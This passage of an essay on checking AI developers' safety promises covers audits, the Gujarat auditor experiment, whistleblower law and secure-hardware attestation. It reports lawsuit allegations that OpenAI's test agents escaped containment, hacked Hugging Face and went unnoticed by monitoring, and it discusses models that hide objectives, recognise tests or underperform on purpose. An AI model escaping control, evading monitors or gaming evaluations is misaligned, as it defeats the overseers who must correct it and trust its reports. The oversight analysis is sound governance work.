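| It monitored its models robustly and tested them under constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
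| Its test environments were secure enough to contain the models | The environments were flawed, and OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments, and broke its own internal policies |

Headwaters Wire reports that one of these policies, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous monitoring that OpenAI allegedly never put in place. If California proves this, it will have used OpenAI's own voluntary policy as evidence against the company.

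OpenAI could argue that words such as "robust" and "secure" are puffery. "Constant oversight" is harder to dismiss, because a court could check the logs to see whether anything was watching the agents. But that phrase is also ambiguous. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A court might have to decide whether monitoring by software that missed an attack for days counts as oversight.

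The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general act against deceptive business practices without showing that any particular customer relied on a statement or lost money. Each violation can cost each defendant $2,500, far less than the maximum under SB 53. But the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 100,000 Californians who saw a misleading assurance, each defendant could owe up to $250 million. The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said, so even a company that had promised nothing could lose on it if its tests endangered the public.

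Little of the evidence came from OpenAI's routine reports. Hugging Face discovered the July attack and told OpenAI. OpenAI and others then found similar incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of these cases, because the law generally treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody is hurt. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

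California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". The company allegedly sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If this is true, even a state with the power to demand documents could not quickly find out what had happened. But a company may have legitimate reasons to contest a broad subpoena, such as protecting details that would help hackers, and a judge can decide which documents it must hand over.

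Barmann quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. His objection that OpenAI is being singled out is a reasonable answer to the charge that it was unusually reckless, but a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests.

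California's allegations have not been tried. If the case goes to trial, a court will have to decide what OpenAI's assurances meant and whether they were true. The jury in Musk's lawsuit never decided those questions about OpenAI's founding promises. California's suit does not depend on the memorandum Bonta and OpenAI signed in 2025, so the state can act on statements that OpenAI never made to it directly.

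### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against companies anywhere in the country for unfair or deceptive practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands and that the investigation had begun that summer.

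Most of what outsiders know about the demands comes from one unnamed person cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with their own records, which outsiders can seldom do.

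The demands do not accuse either company of breaking the law, and the FTC may decide not to sue. The FTC must generally keep the documents it collects confidential, so the public may never see them unless the investigation leads to a lawsuit or settlement.

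## Ways to check what is not published

Regulators can demand a company's private records, but they usually do so only after something has gone wrong. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wanted checking to be routine. They proposed that developers make claims precise enough for others to test, and described institutional, software and hardware tools that would make the tests possible.

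Evidence can be checked without being published. An auditor can inspect it in confidence, an employee can report it to an official, or secure hardware can prove one fact about a model without revealing the model. These methods suit conduct that is hidden but verifiable, but they do not help when a promise has no criterion for judging whether it has been kept, such as OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity.

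### What auditors need to see

Suppose a developer says its chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons. An auditor could send the chatbot a thousand dangerous requests and count the refusals. Even an accurate count could mislead, because the developer may also run an internal model that refuses nothing, or may loosen a filter the week after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error, in which the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it.

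Under the proposal, auditors would therefore examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Records of hardware use could expose a large training run that the company never mentioned. Interviews could expose an undocumented habit of cutting corners.

Few audits can go this deep, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit's result.

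| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and some private documents about it | Possible now |
| 2: Moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, records of computing use and release decisions, and staff from several departments | Possible by mid-2026 with more investment |
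| 3: High | Several years | The internals of every model, and any other area that causes concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

Auditors at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but may well miss fraud, because they still rely on much of what the company tells them. At level 2, they can repeat some of the company's tests and check whether the model they examined is the one customers use. The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

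In December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. They tested models once rather than continuously, often under confidential contracts, and rarely looked at how the companies were run. The proposal counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach level 1.

Readers also need to know what an audit found. Under the proposal, the public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. The company could correct factual errors but could not influence the conclusions. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example when the company replaced a safety filter.

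### Gujarat's experiment with pollution auditors

Even a well-informed auditor may slightly distort findings to keep a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested a remedy.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

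The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
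- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some plants under the old system, which showed how unreliable its audits were. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Auditors reported a figure between three-quarters of the limit and the limit 73 per cent of the time, but only 19 per cent of the back-check readings fell in that range. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

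The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The table covers all the pollutants in the comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The bottom row is a rough calculation from the researchers' estimates, and assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as excessive. It suggests that the detection rate more than doubled. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, whereas 14 per cent of the back-check readings fell there.

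About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

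Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They think the changes support one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. But auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

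### Who will choose the AI auditors

AI companies are adopting something closer to Gujarat's old system. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

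The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

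Outsiders can easily check the hiring deadline if each company names its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could apparently meet the hiring deadline by commissioning a few weeks' work on a single model.

An audit can be useful even when the client pays for it. Listed companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors still rely on those audits. But in the United States, a separate body decides who may audit listed companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The paper also proposes making auditors disclose their financial ties and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. It cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. AI auditors could hardly avoid such dependence,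 because there are few frontier developers.

Gujarat's central fund would be fairly simple to copy. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and a regulator could use it to pay the auditors. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, since few organisations can audit a frontier developer, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the first year of Gujarat's experiment.

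Two other differences matter more. First, Gujarat's back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same technology as the auditors, whereas honest experts may disagree about whether an AI company's safety team has enough influence. Second, Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, so plants had a reason to care what auditors reported. An AI company that gets a bad report under a voluntary accord may suffer only embarrassment if the report is published, and no consequences if it stays private.

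### How protecting staff raises the detection rate

Staff can notice a problem long before an auditor visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims.

Suppose 20 employees know that their company has broken a promise, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 33 per cent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to 64 per cent. But the company could respond by telling fewer people. If only five knew, the chance of at least one report would fall to 23 per cent, lower than before the protection.

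Protection can also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 employees has a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that the company broke a promise, an honest company faces about a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistaken report. In the detection model, false alarms give a company less reason to keep its word, so it helps if somebody can investigate a report before it becomes public.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report problems to someone who can investigate. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not silence or punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with the power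 to investigate.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's special protection does not cover most engineers, or anyone who takes their concerns to a journalist. It also does little for promises unrelated to catastrophic risk, so an employee who learns that the company has dropped a plan to share its profits widely may have nothing to report under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law covers other kinds of lawbreaking, but a company can often abandon a voluntary pledge without breaking any law. Even an employee who wins in court may struggle to find another job in an industry with so few employers.

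### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate a leak from legitimate cooperation with outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a later statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say exactly what the three had done.

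The researchers dispute this account, and Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

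*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for AI whistleblowers, adds that Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. It notes that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. It accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so.

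Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and even an approved contact could tell an evaluator too much. Whoever is right, staff who do not know which disclosures led to the dismissals may tell evaluators less. The researchers said they feared the episode had already made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

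SB 53 probably does not cover what Korbak described, since METR is a private organisation. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what its staff may tell an evaluator and giving the evaluator a copy. If a manager later told staff to say less, the evaluator could cite that document.

### Proving which model took a test

A developer that publishes a good test score may have tested a different model from the one it sells. Secure hardware can rule this out without revealing the model. Some processors can create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the owner of the machine should be unable to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests inside one:

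1. The sealed area starts with software that anyone can inspect, and creates a secret key that stays inside.
2. The chip signs a statement that identifies this software. The developer and the auditor check the signature using the chip maker's public key.
3. The developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that neither can read the other's material.
4. The sealed area runs the test. It also calculates a fingerprint of the model and of the test, a short code that would change if anyone altered either of them.
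5. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model inside a sealed area, the software compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. The customer receives signed proof that the answer came from the tested model.

The developer therefore cannot swap the model unnoticed, and it cannot train the model on test questions it has never seen.

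The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service, using a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with a sealed area | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without one | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip without one | $0.12 | 202 |

The sealed area made the test about 2.2 times as expensive as on a similar processor without one, and about 48 times as expensive as on a graphics chip, the kind that usually runs large models. Processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Ten million tokens would cost $580, which is still a small amount for a frontier developer. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with their own sealed areas could cut the overhead to about five times.

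Size is a harder problem than cost. The largest models need many graphics chips working together, which the secure hardware did not support when the researchers wrote. They had to compress even their small model to fit the hardware. The compressed version answered 51 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip.

Everyone involved must also trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A signed score proves only that a particular model got that score on a particular test, not that the test is a good measure of danger.

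### Checking records of computing use

Verifiers could use computing records to check other promises, such as a promise not to start a very large training run. In a method Scher and Thiergart describe, the company keeps a register of what its chips did and for how long. A verifier confirms as much of the register as possible, then works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough to break the promise.

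Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which can provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and promises not to start a training run that needs 15 million. If a verifier can account for 60 million chip-hours, the remaining 12 million are too few for the forbidden run. If the verifier can account for only 50 million, the company could have hidden the run in the other 22 million. It could also spread the run over two months, so the verifier has to keep a running total of unaccounted chip-hours.

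To check the register, the verifier could re-run parts of some jobs and compare the results. A random sample of 60 jobs would include at least one false job 95 per cent of the time if one job in 20 were false, but only 6 per cent of the time if one in 1,000 were. The verifier would do better to favour jobs that used the most chip-hours, because a forbidden training run is likely to be among them.

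Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about governments that do not trust each other. Re-running jobs between such governments would require a data centre that both sides trust to keep secrets, and most of the methods they discuss need years of research. Checking a company under domestic law should be easier. They point out that physical access, such as letting inspectors visit data centres and count chips, can often replace advanced technology.

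An auditor could use the same kind of records to check OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for Superalignment, but someone would first have to settle which reading of the promise is correct.

### What tests of behaviour cannot show

Most evidence about a model's safety comes from observing its behaviour, even when secure hardware confirms its test scores. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such evidence cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during every test produces the same results as a model without one.

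Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and a test exposes half of such models. A model that passes has about a 5 per cent chance of having one. If it passes ten unrelated tests of the same quality, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. But if models with hidden objectives can always recognise a test and behave well, they will pass all ten, and the chance stays at 10 per cent.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of behaviour are good evidence for other claims. Tests can show that a model is able to do something, or that its bias stays within a stated limit. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder, because it might do badly on the tests on purpose.

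They also compared the evidence that laws, guidelines and voluntary schemes around the world call for with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They judged the gap for SB 53 among the most serious, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access to a model's internals. This seems a little harsh on the law, which requires developers to assess their models and publish the results, but does not require proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu themselves distinguish satisfying a law from verifying a safety claim. Readers may wrongly treat a compliant report as proof that a model is safe.

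Methods that look inside a model could help outsiders check what developers do not publish. Seth and Sankarapu cite research on linear probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. In realistic tests, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, they would flag about ten honest answers for every deceptive one they caught. Independent evaluators also seldom have the access that probes require. Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough to settle the question alone, but want developers to add them to the access they already give evaluators voluntarily.

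An auditor can still find out whether the developer ran the tests it named on the model it released, whether it left out any bad results, whether its monitoring was switched on, and who approved the release. A developer can be held to promises about these things, but nobody can yet confirm a promise that a model will never deceive its users.

### The costs of access

Anyone who sees a developer's secrets could leak them, deliberately or by accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers. It suggests showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of an audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

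Audits at the higher levels would also take the company's staff and the auditors months or years of work. If only careful developers pay for audits, careless rivals can spend the money they save on getting ahead, which is an argument for requiring audits of every frontier developer. In Gujarat, the new system paid auditors almost twice the usual price, though still only about $900 per plant.

A bad audit may be worse than none if people believe it. Gujarat's regulator distrusted its auditors so much that it barely used their reports, so the bad audits wasted money but misled few people. Readers of AI audits may be more trusting. Financial auditors have long faced this problem, because the public tends to think an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI auditors could reduce the confusion by stating at the top of each report which models they did and did not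 examine, how far they relied on the company's word, and what changes would make their findings out of date.
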